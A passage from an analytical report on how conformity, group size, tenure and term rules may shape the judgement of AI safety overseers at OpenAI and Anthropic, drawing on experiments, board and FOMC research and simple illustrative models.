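By the seventh generation of MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, no one in the groups had ever heard the experimenters' plants give estimates. The newest members of the 12-inch groups still gave 70% of their estimates within the range the plants had taught, while the 18-inch norm had almost disappeared. The experiment had only two groups for each condition, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference in how well the two norms survived is large.

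A safety committee's norm is more likely to resemble the 12-inch version. For example, members may have come to think that two weeks is enough time to review test results. A newcomer who would have asked for four has no obvious way to show that two is too few, and two weeks isn't absurd enough to make anyone protest.

Some features of committees could also make their norms last longer than those of strangers in a dark room. In a light experiment, Lynne Zucker told some participants to think of the experiment as an organisation, where jobs continue when one person retires and another arrives. Norms passed more strongly from one generation to the next under these conditions, according to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* The SSC has a chair, formal powers and regular procedures, so new members can see that it existed before they joined.

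Norms can also develop from facts. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, a set of experiments from 2025, participants read a factual warning, for example that purple berries are poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks. As information passed along chains of four generations, new norms emerged. Something similar could happen on a committee if members once had a good reason to skip a test and their successors remember only that the committee doesn't ask for it.

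### An illustration with five seats

A small model illustrates how slowly a committee's view might change even when its membership changes quickly. It is not an estimate for any real committee.

Suppose a committee has five seats and replaces its longest-serving member every year. The five original members all think that a typical release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Every newcomer arrives believing that the chance is 10%, then settles on a mixture of that figure and what the four incumbents think:

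settled view = w × incumbents' average + (1 − w) × 10%

Here w is the weight the newcomer gives to the incumbents' view. If w is 0.8, the first newcomer settles on 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, and the committee's average rises to 2.3%. The next newcomer learns from three original members and the first newcomer, and so on.

| Weight on the incumbents' view | Committee's average after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
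|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

After five years, all the original members have left. With a weight of 0.8, the committee's view is still closer to theirs than to the one every newcomer brought. With a weight of 0.95, most of the original view remains after ten years.

A weight of about 0.8 would also bring a four-seat group roughly to where MacNeil and Sherif's 12-inch groups finished. The real groups stayed closer to the norm at first and then dropped it faster, which suggests the weight isn't constant.

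The model is a simplification in which members never change their minds after their first year, no new evidence arrives, and incumbents learn nothing from newcomers. It also doesn't show whose risk estimate is right. A high weight protects the committee from a series of alarmed newcomers if the true risk is 2%, but keeps it complacent for years if the true risk is 10%.

### Why directors keep doubts to themselves

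People can go along with a group without coming to believe it. In Solomon Asch's experiments, six to eight collaborators gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched another in length, and a real participant answered near the end. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, reports that Asch's 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials in which the group did, and that 44 close repetitions of the experiment averaged 25%. Most answers were still correct, and because the right answer was easy to see, many of the participants who gave the wrong one were presumably trying not to stand out.

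Company directors describe a similar reluctance. The economist Malenko cites a 1989 survey by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position. One of their main reasons was that they feared seeming incompetent or uninformed. Another director explained his approval of a controversial loan by saying it was "hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". The fear of seeming uninformed could be stronger on an AI safety committee, where a retired general or a drug company executive has to question specialists about technical tests.

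When some members of a group keep quiet about their doubts, others can become less likely to speak. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members privately doubt something but each thinks that the others support it. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for it in a survey of outside directors at medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. They were then less likely to voice those concerns, and the board was less likely to change the strategy.

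Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a small Denver charity whose board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell, the vice president, disliked the idea but thought she was alone because nobody else objected. When she finally spoke, several others quickly agreed. The quarrel that followed helped to end the charity, so her colleagues had some reason to be cautious.

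On a hypothetical safety committee, four of the five members have doubts about a release, but each will speak only after someone else objects. All four stay silent and the release goes ahead. With the same private opinions, the outcome would change if one of the four were a newcomer who didn't know that members usually wait. She would object, the other three would follow, and the committee would vote four to one against the release.

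Westphal and Bednar found that pluralistic ignorance was most likely where directors had few friends on the board and came from different backgrounds. Directors who know each other well are perhaps better at guessing what the others think, although friendship can also weaken oversight of a chief executive. Newcomers usually start with few friends in the group, whatever their background. Mixed backgrounds bring different knowledge to a safety committee, but they may also make its members slower to admit their doubts.

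James Westphal suggested to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that boards appoint a devil's advocate, or have members write down arguments for and against a plan anonymously for the leader to read out. A safety committee could easily adopt the written version. Five members who know each other's specialities might guess who wrote each note, but even signed notes would stop them from adjusting their opinions to match the first speaker's.

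Directors who act against managers may face social consequences. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) examined directors who had taken part in changes that gave boards more control over management. Other members of the corporate elite could punish these directors informally by keeping them at a distance. Westphal and Khanna saw this social distancing as a way for the elite to discourage directors from limiting managers' freedom. It requires no threat or formal decision, because directors soon notice when colleagues stop asking for their opinion.

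The elite described in that study has since changed. Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies in the 2000s became less keen to recruit directors who already sat on many boards, and that the tight network linking large American companies broke up. In 2000, 61 people sat on five or more major boards, and by 2012 only one did. When they revisited a classic study of how the elite socialised its members, its conclusion no longer held. A director who annoys one chief executive today is less likely to meet the same people on four other boards.

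Frontier AI may be an exception, because the people who build, test and regulate these models form a much smaller circle. Someone with Christiano's career could meet the same researchers in several roles, so their disapproval might follow him from one role to the next, as it no longer does for most company directors. But many people in the field would also admire an overseer for stopping a dangerous release, and no study has measured which reaction is stronger.

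Agreeing with chief executives can eventually harm them too. *Set up for a Fall*, which used surveys of American chief executives, managers and directors from 2001 to 2007, found that companies were slower to change a failing strategy when people around the chief executive flattered him and echoed his opinions. The resulting poor performance may also have made his dismissal more likely.

### New members of the Federal Reserve's committee

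The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, resembles a safety committee more than most company boards do. Its members receive briefings from the same staff, discuss uncertain evidence and make decisions that affect the public. Researchers can also study decades of its transcripts.

The Federal Open Market Committee has a strong norm of public agreement. According to *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), members often disagree during discussion but formally dissent only when they feel very strongly that a decision is wrong. One member said in a meeting that it was "institutionally important for us to project an ability to agree". Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Federal Reserve Bank, quotes two other economists who noted that nobody on the committee dissented between September 2020 and June 2022. Economists outside the Fed disagreed widely during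 those years.

A unanimous vote can therefore conceal useful disagreement. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, measured how much disagreement appeared in the minutes of FOMC meetings but not in the votes. Adding this measure to a forecast of economic growth based on 123 public data series reduced the forecast's errors by about 4% to 6%. The committee's published growth projections and stated view of the risks did not produce the same improvement. When hidden disagreement was high, growth tended to be higher than the public data suggested.

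*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied how inexperienced members of the Federal Open Market Committee behave when they know that others will read what they say. The Fed had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s, but members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993, Fed chair Alan Greenspan revealed that the Fed had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

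Publication should matter most to members who still have a reputation to make. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how less and more experienced members changed after 1993, using this equation:

behaviour = member's usual level + meeting effect + η × experience + φ × (experience × publication)

The meeting effect accounts for anything that influenced all members on the day, such as a recession. The coefficient η accounts for changes in members as they gain experience, with or without publication. The coefficient of most interest is φ, which measures whether publication affected experienced and inexperienced members differently.

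The table shows how a member's behaviour changed relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The percentages are relative to the average before publication.

| Behaviour | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | Not reported | Up 3.5% |

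Members prepare in advance for the discussion of the economy. The less experienced members brought more data to it and covered more topics, which suggests that they worked harder between meetings. The discussion of what to do is more spontaneous, and these members spoke less often in it, asked far fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were a little less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

Even so, the less experienced members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues estimated a member's influence from whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. The less experienced members asked fewer questions, but their extra preparation seems to have given their colleagues more reason to listen.

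These results show how careers and publicity affect a committee, which is not quite the same as socialisation. Hansen and colleagues counted years of work anywhere in the Federal Reserve, so a veteran employee could count as experienced on their first day on the committee. They also measured how members reacted to publication, so inexperienced members might not conform more than their colleagues when no outsider will read the record.

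The Fed's experience suggests that publishing full transcripts of the SSC's meetings, even years later, could make new members prepare better but question managers less. Publishing a list of the committee's decisions and the reasons for them, without each person's remarks, might deter fewer of those questions.

### When newcomers change the group

Newcomers can also influence the group. Serge Moscovici and his colleagues argued in 1969 that a minority can change a majority's judgement if it holds its position consistently. A majority may dismiss one objection as a mistake, but if someone calmly repeats it for a year, the others have reason to wonder what they have missed. The 1969 argument challenged the assumption that social influence simply means conformity to the majority.

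Moreland and Levine also distinguished assimilation, the changes a group produces in a newcomer, from accommodation, the changes a newcomer produces in the group. Both occurred in the light experiments. Each new participant learned the exaggerated norm and slightly weakened it, so a series of people who mostly conformed eventually got rid of it without an argument.

In a 1971 experiment, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found that newcomers kept easy procedures but replaced complicated ones. As MacNeil and Sherif describe it, groups of three played a game in which each person chose a number without consulting the others, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. Some groups inherited an easy procedure and others a complicated one. The easy procedures lasted through all 11 generations, although others would have worked just as well. Groups had replaced the complicated procedures with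 easier ones by the fourth generation.

This selectiveness could help or harm safety. Newcomers might drop a pointless ritual, or a demanding check whose purpose nobody has explained to them. A committee that wants its successors to keep such a check should write down the accident or failure that led to it.

Newcomers are probably hardest to sway on matters they can check for themselves. In Asch's experiments, most participants continued to report what they saw, while the people watching the moving light had little to rely on except each other. A release decision involves both facts that a new member can check, such as whether a test is missing from the file, and judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The incumbents' habits are likely to have more influence on the judgements.

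### Four explanations of growing agreement

Suppose a new overseer often disagrees with the committee in her first year and almost never in her third. She may have given in to the group, but other explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

Selection means that the agreement comes from who joins and who leaves. It can make a committee more uniform if chief executives or directors favour like-minded candidates and frustrated members resign, but it cannot explain a change in one person. The overseer may instead have learned facts, for example that a safeguard she distrusted works well. Outward compliance means she still has doubts but no longer expresses them. Changed belief here means she has sincerely adopted her colleagues' view without evidence that would justify the change.

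| Explanation | What private records would show | What happens when she leaves | Sensible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | New members agreed with the committee before they joined | Her view stays the same | Change who chooses the members |
| Learning facts | Her view moves after particular evidence, and outsiders who see that evidence move too | Her view stays the same until new evidence arrives | None needed |
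| Outward compliance | Her private view differs from what she says in meetings | She may voice her old doubts again | Written opinions before discussion; protection for dissenters |
| Changed belief | Her private view moves towards the group's, but outsiders with the same evidence don't move | Her new view may persist or slowly fade | Regular contact with outsiders; independent advice |

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need her private opinion before her first briefing. They could ask her how likely specific events are, such as someone defeating a model's main safeguard within three months of its release. They would repeat the questions every few months and compare her answers with what she said in meetings. A few outside experts, bound by the same confidentiality, would read the same documents but never meet the committee.

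She might begin at 20% and the other members at 5%, then say 6% in meetings a year later. If her private answer is still 19%, she is complying outwardly. If it is also 6%, learning is the likely explanation when the outsiders' answers have moved from 20% to about 7%, and changed belief is more likely when they have stayed near 20%. Researchers could also check whether her forecasts had become more accurate, since the questions about safeguards would eventually have known answers.

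*People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* used part of this design. The researchers randomly assigned students to groups with cautious or risk-seeking norms, so students could not choose a group that already suited them, and invited them back three days later. A second session can help show whether a norm has a lasting effect or only shapes answers while the group's influence is fresh. The experiment also shows how hard it is to follow people over time, since only 138 of the original 471 participants had usable results from both sessions.

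A single committee of five would give much weaker evidence than that, even if all its members cooperated, because one person may change for reasons unrelated to the group. Researchers would need to combine results from many committees, perhaps including hospital boards and financial regulators as well as AI developers. Each committee could still learn something from its own records, particularly if a member's private answers kept differing from what they said in meetings.

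### Who trains the overseers at AI developers

The clearest public rule about training safety overseers is in OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General. It requires directors who sit on both boards to take an annual course given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. As worded, the agreement doesn't require the course for the people most clearly responsible for independent safety oversight. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't have to attend because he cannot sit on the company's board. Christiano doesn't have to either, because he only observes that board's meetings. The agreement doesn't prevent OpenAI from inviting them.

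The outside lawyers could balance the influence of the company's own officer on the course, but the agreement does not specify who chooses them. It also does not require training in how to read a safety evaluation, question a technical expert or record a disagreement.

New SSC members probably learn more from ordinary work than from any course. Managers brief the committee before major releases, and existing members can explain how they handled earlier ones. Newcomers therefore learn the facts and the committee's customs from the same people, so even they find it hard to tell the two apart. When a colleague calls a test result normal, it may be typical of AI models or merely what the committee has got used to.

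OpenAI's embedded assessors could make this easier. A new member who heard from METR or Apollo Research before the managers' first briefing would have something to compare it with. The agreement also makes members of a different committee, Mission & Strategy, available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Similar meetings for the SSC would let its members talk regularly with someone who does not share the committee's habits.

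A new trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, such as Stubbs, will presumably learn a good deal from the company's staff, though the trust can afford its own advisers. Liddell and Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board within about two months of each other and are the only members of its safety and risk committee. They had no long-serving colleagues there to imitate, so the committee's norms may have come from their other careers and from the managers who brief them.

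Christiano's situation is closer to the five-seat illustration, because he joined four people who had already worked together for two years. But he arrived with long experience of the subject and had said publicly that the industry is not on track to control its risks, a position it would be embarrassing to drop quietly. Both should make him less likely to defer. He also wrote that the other members' seriousness had encouraged him, which may be the start of well-founded trust or of a reluctance to criticise them.

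Members' public statements reveal little about what happened next. Kolter testified that managers had not resisted his committee's requests, but this describes the committee's relations with the company, not how its members influence each other. The committee's discussions are confidential, so outsiders would not hear about any disagreements, and the lack of public dissent is not evidence of conformity.

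Christiano's statement on joining could become more useful with time. If he says in 2029 that OpenAI has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, he may have been persuaded by better safeguards or by three years of working with friendly colleagues. The reasons he gives would help outsiders judge which, as would the opinions of researchers who shared his concerns in 2026 and never joined a developer's board.

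## Group size and length of service

Christiano joined four others on OpenAI's SSC, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. None of these people has served on their committee for three years. A small group gives each member more influence but fewer allies, and new members have had little time to learn the business or befriend its managers.

Nearly all the research on group size and length of service concerns ordinary company boards. Economists have mostly judged those boards by profits and share prices, so their findings are only an indirect guide to how well a committee would catch a dangerous model.

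### What changes as a group grows

A larger group has more total time for the work and can cover more subjects. It can also make dissent easier, because a member who distrusts a test result may find an ally among four colleagues but has to contradict her only colleague on a committee of two.

Size also encourages free riding, which means leaving work to others and sharing the benefit. Suppose a long test report arrives before a meeting, and every member gains if at least one of them reads it closely. Reading it costs a member 20% of that gain, and nobody arranges who will do it. In equilibrium, each member skips the report with a probability q that makes reading and skipping equally attractive:

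q = (cost ÷ benefit)^(1 ÷ (n − 1))

On a committee of two, each member skips the report 20% of the time, so there is a 4% chance that nobody reads it. On a committee of five, each member skips it 67% of the time, and the chance that nobody reads it rises to 13%. With ten members, the chance that nobody reads it is 17%.

A chair can prevent this by assigning each report to a named reader. Coordination problems are harder to fix. In an hour's discussion, five people can speak for 12 minutes each but sixteen people for less than four, and each additional member makes an urgent meeting harder to arrange.

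### Evidence from company boards

*Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) is the best-known evidence for small boards. Yermack studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the book value of assets), even after he adjusted for company size, industry, growth opportunities and managers' shareholdings. In an earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (1994), he found that value fell as boards grew from four to ten directors and then levelled off.

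This does not prove that large boards cause poor performance, because a company that is already in trouble might add directors to help it recover.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), who later measured co-option, offered another explanation in *Boards*. They found that Q was highest at companies with very small or very large boards, but attributed this pattern to mixing two kinds of company. Q rose with board size among complex companies, which need more advice, and fell among simple ones. Companies that spent heavily on research also had a higher Q when more directors were insiders, whose knowledge of the company matters more in such businesses.

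On that evidence, a frontier AI developer might benefit from a large board, but the kind of complexity seems to matter too. In *Board Size and Firm Complexity*, Loughran, McDonald and Yang (2025) counted how often 53 words that signal complexity appeared in more than 75,000 annual reports. Companies that used many legal or financial terms, such as "litigation" and "collateral", tended to have smaller boards, and those with more international business or a more complicated structure tended to have larger ones. The economists suggest that a small group is better at overseeing specialised, confidential matters, while a large one brings a wider range of advice.

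The results of AI safety tests are confidential and technical, but judging them may require knowledge of biology, computer security and psychology. A small committee that can consult many advisers would probably suit this work better than a large one.

The best evidence on whether size itself does harm comes from Germany. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the law has required at least 12 supervisory directors at companies with 2,001 to 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 at those with more than 10,000. A company with 10,100 employees should resemble one with 9,900 in most respects other than board size.

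*Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compares companies just above and just below this rule's threshold. It also compares how larger and smaller companies fared when the rule first took effect.

| | Companies near the threshold, 1987–2016 | Introduction of the rule in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compared | 67, with 7,500 to 12,500 employees in Germany | 38 with more than 10,000 employees and 38 smaller ones |
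| Change in return on assets | Down 2 to 3 percentage points | Down 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points |
| Change in Tobin's Q | Down about 0.20 | Down 0.04 to 0.10 |

Return on assets is a year's profit as a percentage of the company's assets. The first column probably understates the effect of a large board, because some companies below the threshold also chose 16 directors. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of having at least 16 by only 33 to 42 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Jenter and colleagues estimated that a large board reduced the return by 5 to 6 percentage points, but they warn that the figure is imprecise.

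The two comparisons cover different decades and have consistent results, which makes a causal effect quite likely. The implications for oversight are less clear. Companies with large boards had lower profit margins and made worse acquisitions, but the researchers found no evidence that those boards paid executives more or replaced chief executives less often. The German companies were also choosing between 12 and 16 directors, half of whom represented employees, so the results are little evidence of whether a safety committee should have two members or five.

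### How many independent opinions?

Adding people to a committee does little to improve its judgement if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each member estimates the chance that a model will cause serious harm. Their errors have a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is r. The variance of the committee's average estimate is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

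m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two members' opinions (r) is 0.5, two members provide the equivalent of 1.33 independent opinions (2 ÷ 1.5), five provide 1.67 (5 ÷ 3), and ten provide 1.82 (10 ÷ 5.5).

| Correlation between members' errors | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
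| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, doubling the committee from five to ten adds the equivalent of only 0.15 of an independent opinion. Instead adding a sixth member whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises the total from 1.67 to 2.25, even if the committee gives all six estimates equal weight.

Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of safety committee members are correlated, but shared briefings probably make the correlation high. If a summary from managers leaves out a failed test, all five members of the SSC will underestimate the risk. Similar careers and the norms that newcomers absorb also raise the correlation. An outside evaluator who reports directly to the committee could therefore help more than adding several members who read the same summary.

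The formula assumes that members are equally able and that the committee averages their estimates. It leaves out another benefit of size, that a single member who notices a missing test can tell the rest. New members with different skills make it more likely that someone will notice.

### Absences and tied votes

Under Delaware's default rule, a committee also decides by a majority of the members present, provided that more than half of its members attend. A company's own documents can change this.

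The default works badly for a committee of two, because both members must attend and both must agree. Liddell could not act alone if Narasimhan were dealing with a crisis at Novartis or had recused himself. If the two disagreed, the committee would make no decision.

The effect of a tie on a two-member committee depends on the committee's powers, which are unclear at Anthropic. If a release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, one reluctant member can prevent a halt, so the committee could be a very weak check. It could be a very strict one if a release needs its approval, because one doubtful member can then stop the release.

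By default, the SSC needs three of its five members to meet. If each member can attend an urgent meeting 90% of the time, a committee of two that needs both members can meet 81% of the time, and a committee of five that needs three can meet more than 99% of the time. Christiano's arrival made the SSC more resilient. With four members, it also needed three to meet, so two absences would have prevented a decision, and a vote with all four present could have ended in a tie.

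When only three members of a five-person committee attend, two votes are enough to clear a model, even if the absent members would have held it back. The SSC could guard against this by requiring four members to be present before it approves a major release.

Anthropic's full board can step in when its committee cannot decide. The board could also appoint a third member, which would prevent most ties and raise the chance of a valid meeting from 81% to 97%. This would improve judgement less, since with a correlation of 0.5 between members' opinions, a third member raises the number of independent opinions only from 1.33 to 1.5.

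Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could tie too, until it fills its fifth seat.

### Learning the company and growing close to it

New directors often miss problems because they don't know the company well. Long-serving directors know it better, but they may have become friends with the managers or approved decisions that they would now have to criticise.

To find out when the disadvantages begin to outweigh the benefits, Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, studied 2,222 listed American companies from 1998 to 2010. They calculated how long each board's outside directors had served on average, which was 8.2 years across the sample. They then estimated an equation of this form:

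Tobin's Q = company effect + year effect + β₁ × tenure + β₂ × tenure² + other factors

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies. Because β₁ was positive and β₂ was negative, the predicted value rose with tenure and then fell. It peaked at −β₁ ÷ (2 × β₂), or about 10 years, with a range of 8 to 11 depending on the analysis. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions on the chief executive's pay followed a similar curve.

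The curve is shallow. An increase in average tenure from five years to seven raised the predicted Q from 1.697 to 1.720, or by 2.7% of a standard deviation. A decrease from 13 years to 11 raised it by 1.3% of a standard deviation. These changes imply that β₂ is about −0.0014, so the predicted Q for a board with an average tenure of two years would be only about 0.09 below the peak.

Poor performance could also cause long tenure, since a struggling company may find it hard to recruit new directors. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, most of which were unrelated to the company's performance. Relative to what the researchers expected, share prices fell by 1.4% over three days when a death moved the board's average tenure away from the best level, and rose by 1% when it moved the average closer. This is good evidence that tenure matters to investors,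 although they may have been reacting partly to the loss of the particular director.

Long tenure did more harm when the chief executive was powerful, for example because they had founded the company or chaired its board. Short tenure did more harm at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, such as those for which financial analysts' forecasts disagreed or proved wrong. Anthropic's chief executive is a founder, and its technology is hard to assess from outside. If the findings apply there, its directors' inexperience is a serious disadvantage now, and their familiarity with the founders could become one later.

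The wider evidence is mixed. Auditors check managers' accounts, so their work is closer to a safety overseer's than most directors' work is. Huang and Hilary cite several studies in which audit quality rose during an auditor's first years with a client and later fell. Some older studies found only a decline, and others only an improvement.

The research on co-option also gives a reason to doubt that long service makes directors lenient, since the stricter monitors had apparently joined before the chief executive. Whether directors joined before or after the chief executive may matter more than how long they have served.

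### The nine-year mark

Under the UK's corporate governance code, a board should explain why it still considers a director independent after more than nine years of service. Hong Kong also uses nine years, unless shareholders vote to keep the director. France and the European Commission use twelve. American companies generally have no fixed limit, but Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, regards more than nine years as excessive.

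The peak at about ten years is for a board's average tenure, whereas these rules apply to individual directors, so it does not directly support them. If every director left after nine years and new ones arrived at regular intervals, the average tenure would be about four and a half years, well below the peak. The UK code is milder than a limit because a board can keep a long-serving director if it gives its reasons. The code's purpose is to identify directors who may have lost their independence, whether or not their experience is good for the share price.

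### How long today's overseers have served

The table shows each overseer's length of service at the start of December 2026. We assume that D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone are still on the SSC, and that Razavi took the investors' seat on Anthropic's board when the company created that seat in 2023.

| Body | Overseer | Joined | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 (board in 2018) | 2.5 years (about 8 on the board) |
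| | Nicole Seligman | May 2024 (board by March 2024) | 2.5 years |
| | Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | 2.5 years |
| | Zico Kolter, chair | August 2024 | 2.3 years |
| | Paul Christiano | September 2026 | 3 months |
| LTBT | Neil Buddy Shah, chair | 2023 | About 3 years |
| | Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | 1.5 years |
| | Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | About 5 months |
| | Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | 6 weeks |
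| Outside directors on Anthropic's board | Yasmin Razavi | 2023 | About 3 years |
| | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | 1.5 years |
| | Chris Liddell | February 2026 | About 10 months |
| | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | About 8 months |

The average length of service is about two years on the SSC, just over a year on the trust and about a year and a half among Anthropic's outside directors, compared with 8.2 years among outside directors in the American study. The difference is partly unavoidable because neither the SSC nor the trust existed in its present form before 2023.

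D'Angelo is the exception. The UK code would require OpenAI to explain, from 2027, why it still considers him independent. He voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which might have made him less trusting of managers than his colleagues are, or more cautious about confronting them again.

Turnover at the trust has been high. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Bernanke joined in July, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Counting Cuéllar's brief stay, three people joined and three left the five-seat trust in ten months.

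Shah is the only founding trustee left, so he can remember why the trust chose its first directors and what Anthropic's managers promised at the time, while Bernanke and Stubbs have to rely on records or other people's accounts. This knowledge gives him a good deal of influence. Anthropic's founders have some influence for the same reason, since they have been at the company since 2021 and know its history better than most of the people overseeing them.

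### One-year terms and reappointment

When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic did not mention a limit on how many one-year terms a trustee could serve. Bahl and Robinson each stayed for more than two years, so their terms must have been renewed at least twice.

Short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has become too close to the company, but also one who is right and annoys the others.

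Small differences in the chance of renewal can make a large difference to expected length of service. Suppose the trustees renew an agreeable colleague's one-year term 90% of the time and an awkward colleague's 70% of the time. The agreeable trustee can expect to serve 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 years, and the awkward one 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years. At $400,000 a year, being awkward costs about $2.7 million in expected fees.

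A non-renewable term of, say, five years would remove this pressure. A trustee could oppose the others in the second year without worrying about a vote in the third. But the trust would have more difficulty removing someone who contributed little. Trustees might also start thinking about their next job as the term ended, and Cuéllar's move to Anthropic shows that this job can be at the company itself.

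Trustees who depend on one another for reappointment may become reluctant to challenge their colleagues, especially the chair. Anthropic's managers would gain from that reluctance only if most of the trustees already agreed with them.

The SSC's members have no announced fixed terms, so they face no regular vote on whether to keep them.

### Three-year terms for Anthropic's directors

Once the founders' special share has lapsed and Anthropic's directors serve staggered three-year terms, only about a third of them will face election each year. Most large American companies, as KSL noted, have moved to electing every director annually, which lets shareholders respond faster when they are unhappy.

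With the change, a director would face three elections in nine years instead of nine. A director who had blocked a profitable release would have more time to be proved right before the next election. The change would also slow down investors who wanted a bolder board. The seven seats would be divided into groups of two, two and three. If the three seats that shareholders fill were in different groups, replacing all three directors would take three annual meetings.

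The effect of the longer terms on the other four seats would depend on whether the trust could still remove its directors at any time. If it could, the longer terms would give those directors little protection from the trustees. If it had to wait for their terms to end, the directors would be more independent of the trust, but the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had stopped questioning managers.

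The evidence on how staggered terms affect a company's value is mixed. Huang and Hilary found that American companies with staggered boards had a higher Tobin's Q, whereas earlier work by Bebchuk and Cohen had suggested the opposite. Either way, Anthropic's longer terms will not protect a director who opposes the founders today, because those terms begin only after most of the founders have left.

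### Why nine years may be the wrong scale

Findings about nine or ten years of service come from industries where a director's knowledge stays useful for years. Someone who learned how a railway or a supermarket chain worked in 1998 probably still understood most of it in 2005, but much of what an overseer learned about AI models in 2024 was out of date by 2026.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an overseer gains useful knowledge at a rate g, and that knowledge goes out of date at a rate δ. Each year of service also costs the committee a fixed amount of independence, c, as the overseer grows closer to managers. Another year is worthwhile until the net gain in knowledge, which shrinks over time, falls to c. This happens after:

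best length of service = ln(g ÷ c) ÷ δ

| Value of learning relative to lost independence (g ÷ c) | Knowledge lost each year | Best length of service |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | About 10% (δ = 0.1) | 10 years |
| 2.7 | About 39% (δ = 0.5) | 2 years |
| 10.9 | About 39% (δ = 0.5) | 4.8 years |

The first row uses parameters chosen to match the peak in the American data. In the second row, knowledge goes out of date faster, and the best length of service falls to two years. In the third, each year's learning is four times as valuable, to reflect the view that AI is harder to understand than most businesses, and the best length rises to nearly five years. Because nobody knows the real parameter values, the model gives a reason to doubt the nine-year figure but can't establish a better one.

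Overseers may also grow close to managers faster than ordinary directors do. The boards in the American study met four or five times a year, or about 40 times in nine years. A safety committee that met every two weeks would meet 40 times in about 18 months. A committee might therefore judge familiarity better by counting its meetings with managers than by counting years.

The work that safety overseers judge could change completely within one three-year term. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years. An overseer appointed to judge models built by people might soon be judging models built mostly by other models. Experience with earlier releases could mislead overseers if it made the new ones seem routine.

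A member who has watched managers through several releases knows whose estimates tend to be too optimistic and which promised safeguards arrived late. A committee with frequent turnover loses that knowledge. The SSC could keep some of it by recording what managers predicted before each release and what happened afterwards, so that new members could check the managers' record before their first briefing.

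## What independent committees have achieved in other industries

The safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new, and their work too confidential, for outsiders to measure their results. Ordinary companies and banks have much longer records. Economists have studied their profits and share prices, as well as workplace injuries and how banks fared in the 2008 financial crisis. Boeing and Facebook are also useful cases, because each set up a board committee after a public failure to prevent a particular kind of harm.

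### Independence and profits

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared large American companies over long periods and found that those with more independent boards did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but they found no evidence that this helped.

*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) suggests that researchers may have found so little effect because independent directors help some companies and harm others, which can average out to zero. Outsiders know less than managers about any company, but the gap is much larger at some companies than at others.

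### When outsiders cannot easily find things out

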